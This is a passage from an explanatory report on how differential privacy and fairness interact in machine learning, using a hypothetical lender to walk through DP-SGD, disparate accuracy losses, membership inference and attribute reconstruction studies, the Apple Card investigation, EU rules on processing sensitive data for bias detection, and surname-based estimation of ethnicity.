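The Commerce order doesn't affect companies that train models privately. For neural networks, these companies mostly use DP-SGD. A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient for every record in a batch. The gradient has one number for each of the model's adjustable weights. Together, these numbers give the direction and strength of the change that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that record. Ordinary training averages the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly.

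DP-SGD adds two operations:

1. Clipping: if a gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction.
2. Noise: the program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.

In symbols, the total that moves the model is

G = Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise of size σC,

where gᵢ is the gradient for record i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, and σ depends on the privacy budget. Clipping comes first because a single unusual record could otherwise move the model by any amount, and no fixed quantity of noise could hide it.

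Suppose the lender's model already fits group A well, with a typical gradient of length 0.5, but fits group B badly, with a typical gradient of length 4. If the gradients within each group point roughly the same way, group A's influence on the model is 9,000 × 0.5 = 4,500 and group B's is 1,000 × 4 = 4,000. Group B therefore has 47% of the total influence, and training corrects many of the model's mistakes about it. With a limit of C = 1, group A's gradients stay the same, but each of group B's shrinks to 1. Group B's influence falls to 1,000, or 18% of the total, before the program adds any noise.

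The noise also affects group B more, because noise of size 100 is 2.2% of group A's pull and 10% of group B's clipped pull. The lender could remove the bias from clipping by raising the limit to 4, which would restore group B's 47% share of the total pull, but the noise would also grow fourfold, to 400. It would still be 10% of group B's pull and would now be 8.9% of group A's.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses this mathematically for a simple type of neural network. It identifies three sources of unequal losses: how strongly the useful features stand out in each group's data, how much clipping shrinks each group's gradients, and how many records each group has. A large group whose data are harder to learn from can therefore lose more than a small one.

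### What private training does to different groups

Experiments usually compare accuracy between groups, which is not one of the four fairness measures in the lender's table. The lender's model is correct for 86% of group A and 76% of group B. If private training lowered accuracy by one percentage point for group A and eight for group B, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.7 points, from 85% to 83.3%. A lender that checked only the overall figure might think private training had little effect on accuracy.

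Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov were the first to demonstrate such unequal losses, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). When models classified faces by gender or age, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned ones. When models judged the mood of tweets, it reduced accuracy more for people writing in African-American English. In a wildlife dataset, accuracy fell more for species with few photographs, and a model that predicted text got worse mainly for users with large vocabularies. Accuracy tended to fall most where it was already low.

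In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), Xu and colleagues report a test in which private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for an underrepresented one. But on two datasets about people, the minority did not always lose more accuracy. In one comparison, men lost more than women, even though the model trained without privacy protection had been less accurate for women. Xu and colleagues concluded that the loss depends not only on group size but also on the type of model, the privacy method and the complexity of each group's data.

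A loose privacy budget or a nearly balanced dataset does not guarantee equal treatment either. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports that Farrand and colleagues found unequal losses in both situations. It also reports that a very strict budget could narrow the gap, because the model's answers became more random, and so less useful, for everyone.

### Whether better settings remove the gap

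In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues argued that earlier studies had tested DP-SGD unfairly. Training depends on settings such as how much the model changes at each step, how many records each step uses and how many times training goes through the data. The earlier studies had found settings that suited ordinary training and reused them for private training. When de Oliveira and colleagues chose settings specifically for the private models, they concluded that DP-SGD did not necessarily treat groups less equally than ordinary training did.

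Demelius and colleagues re-examined those results and found them less clear. De Oliveira and colleagues had compared groups on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, while most earlier work used accuracy. Even with the reused settings, DP-SGD had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of their five datasets. Better settings removed a gap in some cases but did not help with AUC on the Adult income data.

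Demelius and colleagues then ran their own tests on six datasets with a privacy budget of ε = 5. They tried 384 combinations of settings for the smaller tabular datasets and 150 for each of the others. The table shows whether private training significantly widened the accuracy gap when it reused the ordinary model's settings, and whether tuning the settings for private training then narrowed the gap.

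| Dataset and task | Groups compared | Private training widened the gap | Tuning narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Men and women | Yes | Yes |
| LSAC (passing the bar exam) | Men and women | No | Yes |
| COMPAS (new arrest) | Men and women | Yes | Yes, removing the effect of privacy |
| ACSEmployment (having a job) | People with and without difficulty seeing | No | No |
| CelebA (gender in photographs) | People with and without glasses | Yes | No |
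| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2s and 8s, with most 8s removed | Yes | No |

Tuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets, so it is worth doing, but a lender cannot rely on it to close a gap. The effect of private training also depended on the measure. On Adult, it widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, and on ACSEmployment it did the reverse. Its effects on approval rates, error rates and precision were just as inconsistent. A lender that cares about wrongful refusals in group B therefore has to measure them directly, because they can rise even when the accuracy gap stays the same.

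The combinations with high accuracy tended to have small gaps too, so Demelius and colleagues doubt that searching for both at once would help much more. Any search also uses up privacy budget, because each trial trains on the same people's records. If the budgets add up, 384 trials at ε = 5 use a total of ε = 1,920. Private methods of choosing settings can reduce this total, but the published ε = 5 covers one trained model and excludes the search that selected it.

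### A proof about strict privacy and guaranteed fairness

Experiments cannot show whether a better training method would avoid the conflict altogether. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that in some cases no method can, even with complete information about the population. They considered the strictest form of differential privacy (δ = 0) together with exactly equal error rates. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their argument. Cummings and colleagues had constructed a population on which a model was supposed to be unfair, but the model approved every deserving person in both groups. Agarwal proved a stronger result, which for the lender is as follows.

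Let h be any model that the training method could produce from the lender's 10,000 records, with any probability above zero. Now add or remove one record. Differential privacy with δ = 0 requires that

P[M(D) = h] ≤ exp(ε) × P[M(D′) = h].

The probability on the left isn't zero, so the one on the right can't be zero either. This means the method could also produce h from the altered records. The lender can turn its data into any other dataset by adding and removing records one at a time, and h remains possible at every step, so the method could produce h from any dataset.

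If the method also guarantees fairness, it never produces a model that is unfair to the population it was trained for. Since it can produce h for any population, h must then be fair to every population.

Only a constant model can do that. Any other model h approves one person and refuses another. These two people can always come from different groups, because if both belong to group A, h must treat anyone in group B differently from one of them. Say h approves a person in group A with low debts and refuses a person in group B with high debts. Imagine a population in which everyone in group A has the same debts as the first person and 99% of them default, while everyone in group B has the same debts as the second and 99% of them repay. Then h approves everyone in group A and no one in group B, whether or not they repay, so it fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds by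 100 percentage points. The same argument works with the groups reversed, so the lender can only approve everyone or refuse everyone.

### What escapes the proof

Slightly relaxing the fairness requirement does not help if the guarantee stays absolute. A lender that allowed a gap of 10 or even 50 points would still fail in the imagined population, where the gap is 100 points.

Allowing a small chance of an unfair model helps. The proof requires only that the method have some chance of producing h, however small. Each added or removed record can lower that chance by a factor of exp(ε), so at ε = 1 a hundred such changes can lower it by a factor of about 10⁴³. So a method could be almost certain to produce h for the lender's real borrowers, but almost certain not to for a population in which h would be unfair. Cummings and colleagues showed that a private method can be approximately fair with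 high probability, and gave an efficient algorithm that also keeps the model useful.

The argument also fails when δ is above zero, because the method can then have no chance of producing h from the altered records if its chance of producing h from the original records was at most δ. Agarwal mentions two algorithms from 2019 that combine this weaker form of privacy with equalized odds. DP-SGD also uses a δ above zero, so the theorem does not apply to it.

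The imagined population is also peculiar, because nearly everyone with low debts defaults and nearly everyone with high debts repays. Agarwal suggests that real populations are probably less peculiar and leaves open whether a similar result would hold for them.

A fairness constraint can rule out useful models even without a privacy constraint. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proved that, for some populations, no model that satisfies exact equal opportunity can be more accurate than a constant model. Suppose the lender knew only each applicant's group, and 40% of group B repaid. Its most accurate rule would be to approve group A and refuse group B, which would be right 78% of the time. Equal opportunity would require the same approval rate in both groups, because the lender could not tell repayers from defaulters within a group. The most accurate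 rule would then be to approve everyone, which would be right 76% of the time. A lender in this position should collect better information before concluding that privacy is the problem.

### Rare cases and larger datasets

The weaker form of differential privacy has its own limitation, which Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) describe in *How unfair is private learning?* They studied data with a "long tail", meaning a few common types of people and many rare ones. Suppose exactly one of the lender's past borrowers is a self-employed translator with a large inheritance. An ordinary model can memorise what happened to this person and apply it to the next such applicant. A private model has to be almost the same whether or not this person's record is in the training data, so it can learn very little from that record.

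Sanyal and colleagues proved that for some data of this kind, a private model can be wrong about less than 2.5% of people overall but more than half of those in the rare types. The theorem covers privacy budgets up to ε = 1.11 and assumes that the model makes no mistakes on types that occur more than once in the training data. They also proved that the lender can have both very strict privacy and equal accuracy if it accepts a much less accurate model.

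Here "minority" means all the rare types together, not a group such as B. Group B has 1,000 records, far too many for a model to ignore, but it has one-ninth as many members as group A. A combination of facts that occurs nine times in group A might therefore occur only once in group B, so a larger share of group B's applicants could fall into the tail.

More data reduces the problem for a group of this size. If the lender had 100,000 records with the same make-up, group B's clipped pull on the model would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and noise of size 100 would be 1% of it instead of 10%. Mangold and colleagues proved in 2023 that private training can change common measures of group fairness only by a limited amount, which shrinks as the number of training records grows. The private model's fairness gap therefore approaches the ordinary model's gap, which may itself be large. This result is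 compatible with the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, which assumes that the number of rare types grows as fast as the dataset. A lender that doubled its records but also lent to twice as many unusual kinds of customer would still have a long tail of rare types.

### Training for privacy and fairness together

The most direct remedy is to change how gradients are clipped. Xu and colleagues gave each group its own clipping limit, so the lender could allow longer gradients in group B. FairDP also trains a separate model for each group, with its own limit, and combines the models during training. It aims to guarantee a bound on unfairness.

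Another method draws records from small groups more often. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) tested this and found a smaller accuracy gap than with standard DP-SGD at the same budget on every dataset. The paper describes the effect on accuracy as mild, but on CelebA accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points, and on a wildlife dataset it fell sharply. It narrowed the gap more than group-specific clipping did, but with lower overall accuracy. (Using some people's records more often can also make those people easier to identify, a separate cost of fairness methods.)

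A lender might prefer to cap the difference in approval rates between groups, as Jo and colleagues did for decision trees. Such a cap is awkward to combine with DP-SGD, which protects people by limiting how much each record contributes to a sum. The difference in approval rates can't be split into separate contributions, because each applicant's effect on it depends on how the model treats everyone else. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* introduced RaCO-DP, a variant of DP-SGD that handles such caps. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, instead start with a separate model for each group and merge them into one that satisfies demographic parity, with mathematical guarantees for privacy, fairness and usefulness.

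PATE, another method of private training, may also be less unequal. It splits the private records among many "teacher" models, has them vote on how to label other data, adds noise to the votes and trains a final model on the results. Ferry and colleagues cite a study in which PATE harmed small groups less than DP-SGD did at similar levels of privacy. The number of teachers mattered. With 10 teachers, each would train on about 100 members of group B, but noise could easily change the outcome of a vote. With 500, the votes would be much more robust, but each teacher would train on only about two members of group B.

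Several of these methods need to know who belongs to group B, at least during training, but DPSGD-Global-Adapt does not. It shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of shrinking only the long ones. In the lender's example, dividing everything by 4 leaves pulls of 1,125 and 1,000, so group B keeps its 47% share, but noise of size 100 is now added to a total pull of 2,125 instead of 5,500.

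Demelius and colleagues also tested this method. It did better than standard DP-SGD for most settings on three of the six datasets and rarely did worse. After they tuned both methods, it significantly narrowed the accuracy gap only on CelebA and MNIST, where tuning alone had failed to do so. A lender that doesn't record group membership could therefore reasonably try it, but would need some information about groups to check whether the gap had narrowed.

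## How making a model fairer changes who is exposed

Giving a small group's records more influence can make a model more accurate for that group, but it can also help an attacker tell whose records the lender used. Some other fairness methods make the attacker's task harder.

### When one record decides the answer

Suppose the lender wants both groups to count equally in training. Group A has nine times as many records as group B, so the lender gives each group B record nine times the weight of a group A record.

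Only four past borrowers were self-employed, had been in business for under a year and owed more than 50,000 dollars. Three belonged to group A and defaulted, and one belonged to group B and repaid. A model that scores similar applicants by the share of these borrowers who repaid gives them 25% and refuses them. Without the group B borrower's record, it would give them 0% and still refuse them. The new weights count her record as nine, so the score rises to 9/12, or 75%, and the model approves them. The decision now depends on whether she is in the data. An attacker who sees an approval, and can work out that the model would have refused without her record, learns that she once borrowed from the lender.

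Weighting does not always expose people in this way. If the model treated the two groups entirely separately, multiplying every weight in group B by nine would change nothing, because each person in it would still be one of 1,000. Even without the weighting, that person would be more exposed than someone in group A, who is one of 9,000. Under simplifying assumptions, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* that a record's effect on the scores of similar people is roughly inversely proportional to the size of its group. They add that weighting can help a model fit the small group better, which can make that group's training records harder to distinguish from new ones. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether weighting raises or lowers the risk.

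### Measuring the risk group by group

To measure membership inference for one group, an auditor tests the attack only on training records and new records from that group. Suppose an attack flags 620 of the 1,000 training records in group B and wrongly flags 420 of 1,000 new records. It is right about 62% of the training records and 58% of the new ones, so its score is the average, 60%. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does flagging every record, which is right for all the training records and wrong for all the new ones. If group A's score is 51% and the average over all the lender's borrowers is about 52%, that average hides the higher risk in group B.

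*Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses a different scale, on which random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1, so a score of 60% becomes 0.2.

Many studies also split each group by outcome, which would give the lender four subgroups, the smallest being the 400 defaulters in group B. A common attack flags a record if the model's error on it is below some threshold, and an attacker can set a different threshold for each subgroup. When Chang and Shokri (2020) did this in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, success on the smallest subgroup in their artificial data rose from 52.9% to 61.8%, before they applied any fairness method.

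Exposure is also hard to measure in small groups. If an auditor picks the threshold that works best on the test records, part of the attack's success is luck, especially when there are few records. Kulynych and colleagues showed this using models that ignored their training data, so the attack's true score was exactly 50%. On data built like Chang and Shokri's, an attack with such thresholds appeared to score about 52% on a subgroup of 50 people. Chang and Shokri used this kind of attack, but they compared models with and without fairness constraints, so Kulynych and colleagues expect the bias to cancel out.

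*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that different attacks pick out different training records, so a low score from one attack is only limited reassurance, since another may find people it missed. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir and Craig (2025) studied attacks that guess a hidden trait of people in the training data. Such an attack can be inaccurate overall but accurate for a few vulnerable groups, and Kabir and Craig developed a way for the attacker to find those groups first.

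### The early evidence

Chang and Shokri trained models with and without requiring equalized odds. For artificial data and law student records, the table shows the results for the subgroup on which the model without this requirement was least accurate.

| Data and model | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, ordinary | 47.8% | 41.6% | 60.7% |
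| Artificial, equalized odds | 81.2% | 53.8% | 68.3% |
| Law school, ordinary | 43.4% | 10.8% | 71.1% |
| Law school, equalized odds | 54.3% | 11.8% | 81.8% |

When a subgroup is small or hard to predict, the model can meet the fairness requirement on its training records by memorising the subgroup's members. On the law school data, accuracy for the subgroup rose by 11 percentage points on training records but by only one point on new ones, and the subgroup's members became much easier to identify.

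In the artificial data, attack success on the other three subgroups changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, but for one especially vulnerable record it rose from 63% to 93%. The fairness largely failed to carry over to new people, as the gap in error rates was 0.1 percentage points on the training records and 27.5 on new ones.

The exposed people did not always belong to a minority group. In the law school data, they came from the larger racial group but had the rarer, unfavourable outcome, and they made up 2.7% of the records.

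Limiting the model's size reduced the harm. With decision trees of depth 15, the fairness requirement raised attack success on this subgroup from 87.4% to 95.5%. At depth 5, attack success rose only from 56.1% to 58.3%, but trees this small misclassified most of the subgroup.

A method that adjusted the outputs of a finished model had the opposite effect, lowering attack success on the smallest subgroup in the artificial data from 63.9% to 55.0%. But leakage fell because the model had learned less. The method equalised errors mainly by making the model worse for the other group, where accuracy on the matching subgroup's training records fell from 85.6% to 48.4%.

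Kulynych and colleagues found that small groups can be more exposed even without a fairness method. They used an attack without the threshold bias, kept one group at 2,500 records and varied the other from 100 to 2,500. The smaller the second group, the larger the difference in risk. Some difference remained even when the groups were the same size, because one was harder to learn.

They also proved that fairness can limit this difference:

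difference in risk ≤ 2γ + δ.

For an attacker who sees only decisions, γ is the gap between the groups' approval rates on the training records, and δ is the most that gap may change on new people. If the lender's gap is 1 point in training and 4 points on new people, the risks can differ by at most 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 points on the scale where guessing scores 0. The limit does not cover an attacker who also sees the scores, and it is of little use when fairness fails to carry over to new people, as happened in Chang and Shokri's artificial data.

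By 2022, the prevailing interpretation went beyond what these results established. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) described strong experimental and theoretical evidence that group fairness and individual privacy are incompatible.

### An attacker who sees the model before and after

*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) reported a more complicated picture. The researchers trained neural networks on photographs of faces, with nine images from one group for every image from the other. In the main test, the network judged whether a person was smiling, and the groups were men and women. Retraining it with a method that blends images from the two groups cut the gap in error rates from 21.7 percentage points to 5.6 and raised accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%.

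They attacked the original network, the corrected one and then both together:

| What the attack tries to learn | Original only | Corrected only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an image was in the training data (accuracy) | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| The same (share of training images caught at a 0.1% false alarm rate) | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| The person's gender, from the network's scores | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
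| The person's gender, from its internal numbers | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |

An attacker who saw only the corrected network did worse than one who saw only the original. The correction had made the network less confident about most of its training images, so those images were harder to distinguish from new ones.

Comparing scores from before and after the correction helps reveal who was in the training data, because the correction changes scores for training records differently from scores for new ones. Suppose two loan applicants both score 80% under the lender's corrected model. Before the correction, the applicant in the training data scored 60% and the other, who was not in it, scored 74%. Their scores rose by 20 and 6 points, a difference that the corrected scores alone would not show.

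In the main test, access to both networks raised the accuracy of the membership attack by only 0.8 points over access to the original alone, though it doubled the share of training images identified at the low false alarm rate. With two larger standard networks, accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points. When the researchers changed the imbalance to three images to one, the combined attack did slightly worse than an attack on the original alone, at 58.3% against 58.7%.

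Success at guessing gender rises much more, but an attacker who has the photograph could usually guess gender by looking at it. The result matters more for data such as a loan application, which may not mention the trait.

An attacker could get both sets of scores without difficulty by recording a public service's answers over time, or by complaining about bias and waiting for the company to fix it. Withdrawing the old version does not help if someone has already saved its answers. Tian and colleagues suggest publishing decisions without scores, or training with differential privacy. At a privacy budget of ε = 0.85, the combined attack's accuracy fell to 53.4% for guessing membership and 57.3% for guessing gender from the scores, but the network also became less accurate at its own task.

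### Five fairness methods compared

Suleymanov and colleagues tested more fairness methods in July 2026. They used ten versions of six real datasets, including bank marketing, COMPAS and medical records, as well as an artificial dataset like Chang and Shokri's. They trained decision trees, random forests and neural networks, applied five fairness methods, and ran three kinds of membership attack on each subgroup. They averaged their results over 20 runs.

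| Fairness method | Effect on membership risk |
|---|---|
| Weighting records | Modest reductions for trees and neural networks |
| Adding artificial records | Reductions on the bank and COMPAS data, but not consistently elsewhere |
| Altering inputs to weaken their link with group membership | Sometimes higher, sometimes lower |
| Constraining the model during training | Large reductions for random forests, poor results for trees and neural networks |
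| Adjusting outputs afterwards | Close to 50%, with unpredictable losses of accuracy |

No method consistently raised or lowered the risk. Weighting, which the lender used in the example of the four borrowers, usually lowered it slightly. This is consistent with the argument that a better fit can outweigh the extra influence of each record.

Adjusting outputs looked safest for privacy but could make the model far less accurate for some people. With decision trees on the artificial data, accuracy for people with the negative outcome fell from 34% to 5% in the smaller group and from 88% to 5% in the larger one. Such changes were also hard to see in overall accuracy, which usually stayed within 1 to 3 points of the original across the methods, while accuracy for single subgroups moved by as much as 33 points.

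The smallest subgroups were the most exposed with or without a fairness method. Two of the three attacks used thresholds chosen on the same records used to test them, a practice that Kulynych and colleagues had found to exaggerate risk in small groups. They saw the same pattern with an unbiased attack, so it is probably real, but its size in the 2026 results is uncertain.

### Why the studies disagree

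Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. Tian and colleagues reported that attack success fell from 59.8% to 53.2% for all groups combined, and nine-tenths of the training images came from one group. The weighted averages would be the same if success fell from 60% to 52% for that group and rose from 58% to 64% for the smaller one. These group figures are invented, but they show that a lower overall risk is compatible with Chang and Shokri's finding that the worst-served subgroup became more exposed.

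The effect also depends on the type of model. Suleymanov and colleagues constrained training with the same algorithm that Chang and Shokri used. It did poorly on trees and neural networks, both of which Chang and Shokri had tested, but it reduced risk for random forests, which were not in their study. The newer study therefore limits the scope of the earlier finding but doesn't overturn it.

The studies also differed in how much data was available for the correction. The smallest subgroup in the artificial data had about 50 people, only half of them in the training set. The face network had far more images to learn from, and its accuracy on new faces rose after the correction. A lender could therefore check whether a fairness method makes the model more accurate about new defaulters in group B. If it does, the model has probably learned something general about them, but if accuracy rises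 only on the training records, the model has probably memorised those records.

The attackers in Suleymanov and colleagues' study saw only one version of each model, so the study's finding that risk did not rise uniformly does not cover an attacker who has saved the earlier version's answers.

### Working out group membership from a fairness guarantee

Fairness can help hide which group a person belongs to. Of the 2,380 people the lender's original model refuses, 17% belong to group B, compared with 8% of those it approves, so each decision is a weak clue to a person's group. Under demographic parity, group B makes up 10% of both the refused and the approved, so knowing the decision alone doesn't help anyone infer a person's group.

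However, a fairness guarantee about the whole dataset gives an attacker a different kind of clue. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses it. The attacker first uses other facts about each person in the training data to guess their group, and records how certain each guess is. A program then changes the guesses as little as possible, starting with the least certain, until they agree with the guarantee.

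Suppose the lender announces that its corrected model approves 78% of each group in its training data. The attacker's first guess puts 1,000 people in group B, of whom the model approved only 600. That is 60%, not 78%, so some guesses must be wrong. If the attacker is equally unsure about everyone, the smallest change that fits the announcement is to move 231 refused people from group B to group A. That leaves 600 approvals among 769 people in group B and 7,200 among 9,231 in group A, an approval rate of 78% in both. If 150 of these moves are right and 81 are wrong, the attacker now has 69 more people in the correct group.

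The calculation is feasible even for large datasets because the program only has to find four numbers (how many approved and how many refused people to move in each direction) instead of checking every possible assignment of people to groups.

The researchers tested the attack on three datasets of 45,222 to 135,924 people, with four measures of fairness and two ways of making models fair. The correction improved the attacker's guesses, and it still worked well when the attacker had to estimate how fair the model was. An attacker can sometimes base that estimate on the law. Under the US "80 percent rule", for instance, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and an attacker could assume that a company complies.

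A looser guarantee reveals less, because more guesses are consistent with it. The fairness measure also affects what an attacker can learn. A guarantee of equal opportunity would help an attacker make guesses about the lender's repayers but not about its defaulters.

The attack needs a lot of background knowledge. In the experiments, the attacker knew everything in the training records, including the true outcomes, except group membership, and also had similar records that did list it. The stronger versions also used the model's decision on each training record. A stranger would rarely have all this, but an employee might, or someone who stole a file from which the lender had removed the group column.

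### Adding private training

Suleymanov and colleagues also combined the fairness methods with differential privacy, which usually brought the success of membership attacks close to 50% for every subgroup. As with DP-SGD in earlier studies, accuracy fell unevenly.

In the artificial data, private random forests without a fairness method were 25 points less accurate for the smallest subgroup, while accuracy for the other three changed by about 2 points or less. The pattern was different in the real datasets. The table gives results for the bank data from the runs for two of the attacks. The shares come from Chang and Shokri's smaller version of the same data.

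| Subgroup | Share of records | Change in accuracy, first set of runs (points) | Change in accuracy, second set of runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, common outcome | 2.2% | +4.1 | +14.0 |
| 25 or over, common outcome | 85.2% | +1.6 | +3.4 |
| Under 25, rare outcome | 0.7% | −39.7 | −55.5* |
| 25 or over, rare outcome | 12.0% | −35.0 | −42.6* |

*Accuracy fell below 5%.

The smallest subgroup lost the most, but the second smallest gained. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute such collapses largely to a group's small size, though in the bank data the outcome matters more. The private model seems to have predicted the common outcome for nearly everyone, so it was right about people with that outcome and wrong about the rest, whatever their age.

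Adding a fairness method did not reliably prevent these losses. On COMPAS, the constraint applied during training made them worse. In one set of runs, accuracy for the two subgroups that had already lost most fell by 54 and 43 points, to below 5% in both. The model also became less accurate for some people without fully protecting them. At a budget of ε = 5, attacks on the least represented COMPAS subgroup still scored above 52%, with or without a fairness method.

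Private training nevertheless improved the fairness measures for most methods, because accuracy fell and the differences between groups shrank.

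## Measuring discrimination when group membership is private

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. Suppose the lender has no record of group membership for its 10,000 test borrowers. It still knows that its model approves 7,620 of them and is 85% accurate overall. But group B has only 1,000 members, so these totals are possible whether the model approves all of group B or none of it.

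Many companies are in this position. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, from a voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026).

### Why leaving out the attribute is not enough

Removing an attribute from a model's inputs, an approach called "fairness through unawareness", does not guarantee that the model won't discriminate by it. Other inputs that are correlated with the attribute can stand in for it. For example, hiring models can predict a candidate's ethnicity from the languages on an anonymised résumé. The lender's model doesn't use group membership, only facts such as income, debts, missed payments and time in the job, yet it approves 78% of group A and 60% of group B.

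The lender could also remove proxies such as postcode. But it needs to know who belongs to group B to find out which inputs act as proxies and whether removing them narrowed the gap.

### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share property. A customer service agent couldn't explain the gap to him. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

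US lenders may not consider an applicant's sex, and the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that the card's issuing bank had a programme to keep sex out of its model. Because the model's other inputs could still put women at a disadvantage, the regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through neutral-looking rules.

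Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. The bank could explain its decision about every customer who complained to the Department, but it had not given them those explanations. The law required reasons only when a bank refused credit, not when it set a low limit.

If the lender treated applicants with the same debts and income identically, this kind of regression would find no effect of group membership, even if the approval rates differed by 18 points. The Department acknowledged that credit histories can perpetuate past discrimination. For example, payday lenders typically don't report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit reports, so borrowing from them can damage a person's record but rarely improve it. The Department's report does not explain how the investigators determined which applicants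 were women.

### What EU law allows

The GDPR generally bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, as *EU Digital Laws* notes. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so a European lender can compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them) to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception did not cover deployers (the organisations that use a system), so a bank that had bought its scoring model could not rely on it. It also did not cover systems outside the high-risk class.

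In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the GDPR amendments that were still under negotiation. It entered into force on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deletes Article 10(5) and moves the exception to a new Article 4a. Deployers of high-risk systems can now also use it, as can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These newly included organisations may use it only to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

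Everyone who relies on the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
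- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records state why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting such processing to what was strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The final text applies that test to both existing and new users of the exception.

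Article 4a permits the lender to use data on ethnicity but doesn't provide any, so the lender still has to ask applicants or estimate their ethnicity. The conditions require it to delete the records once it has corrected its model, so it may need to collect new ones to check next year's model. They also ban access by other parties, which appears to prevent the lender from giving the data to an outside auditor under this exception. Developers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias, but the text states that extending the exception to other organisations creates no such duty for them.

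### Guessing from names and addresses

The most common alternative to asking people which group they belong to is to estimate it from public statistics. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from health care research, combines data on how common a surname is in each racial or ethnic group with data on where members of each group live. LinkedIn's version uses tables from the 2010 US Census and gives each person six probabilities, one for each official category.

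Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. Suppose also that 3% of all group B members live in her postcode, compared with 1% of group A. The method multiplies 0.4 by 0.03 to get 0.012 for group B, and 0.6 by 0.01 to get 0.006 for group A. Group B's figure is two-thirds of the total, so the method estimates a 67% chance that she belongs to group B. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is often untrue.

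The lender then counts her as 0.67 of a person in group B and 0.33 in group A:

estimated approval rate for group B = Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is a person's chance of belonging to group B, and vᵢ is 1 if the model approves her and 0 if it refuses her.

This can hide much of a gap even when the probabilities are right on average. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's applicants each have an 80% chance of belonging to group B and the other 9,000 each have a 2.2% chance. If the true approval rates are 78% for group A and 60% for group B, the model approves 636 people in the first set and 6,984 in the second. The formula then gives approval rates of 77.3% for group A and 66.4% for group B, a gap of 11 points instead of 18. The formula is right only if approval does not depend on group among people with the same estimate. If members of group B were approved more often than others with the same estimate,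 the formula would put group B's approval rate too low.

A lender can estimate applicants' ethnicity using only their names and addresses, without their knowledge. In the EU, an estimate of a named person's ethnicity would probably count as special category data, so the legal restrictions would still apply.

A company can also deliberately make its guesses about group membership less accurate. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) argues that accurate guesses are an unnecessary privacy risk. In one of its experiments, adding 40% random noise cut the accuracy of the guesses to 58% and gave a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 0.41.

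### Computing on encrypted data

LinkedIn also wanted to avoid keeping a table of its members' estimated races. Its system splits the work between a fairness team, which estimates the probabilities, and a product team, which holds the results of the model under test:

1. The fairness team encrypts the members' identities and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
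2. The product team encrypts the identities a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
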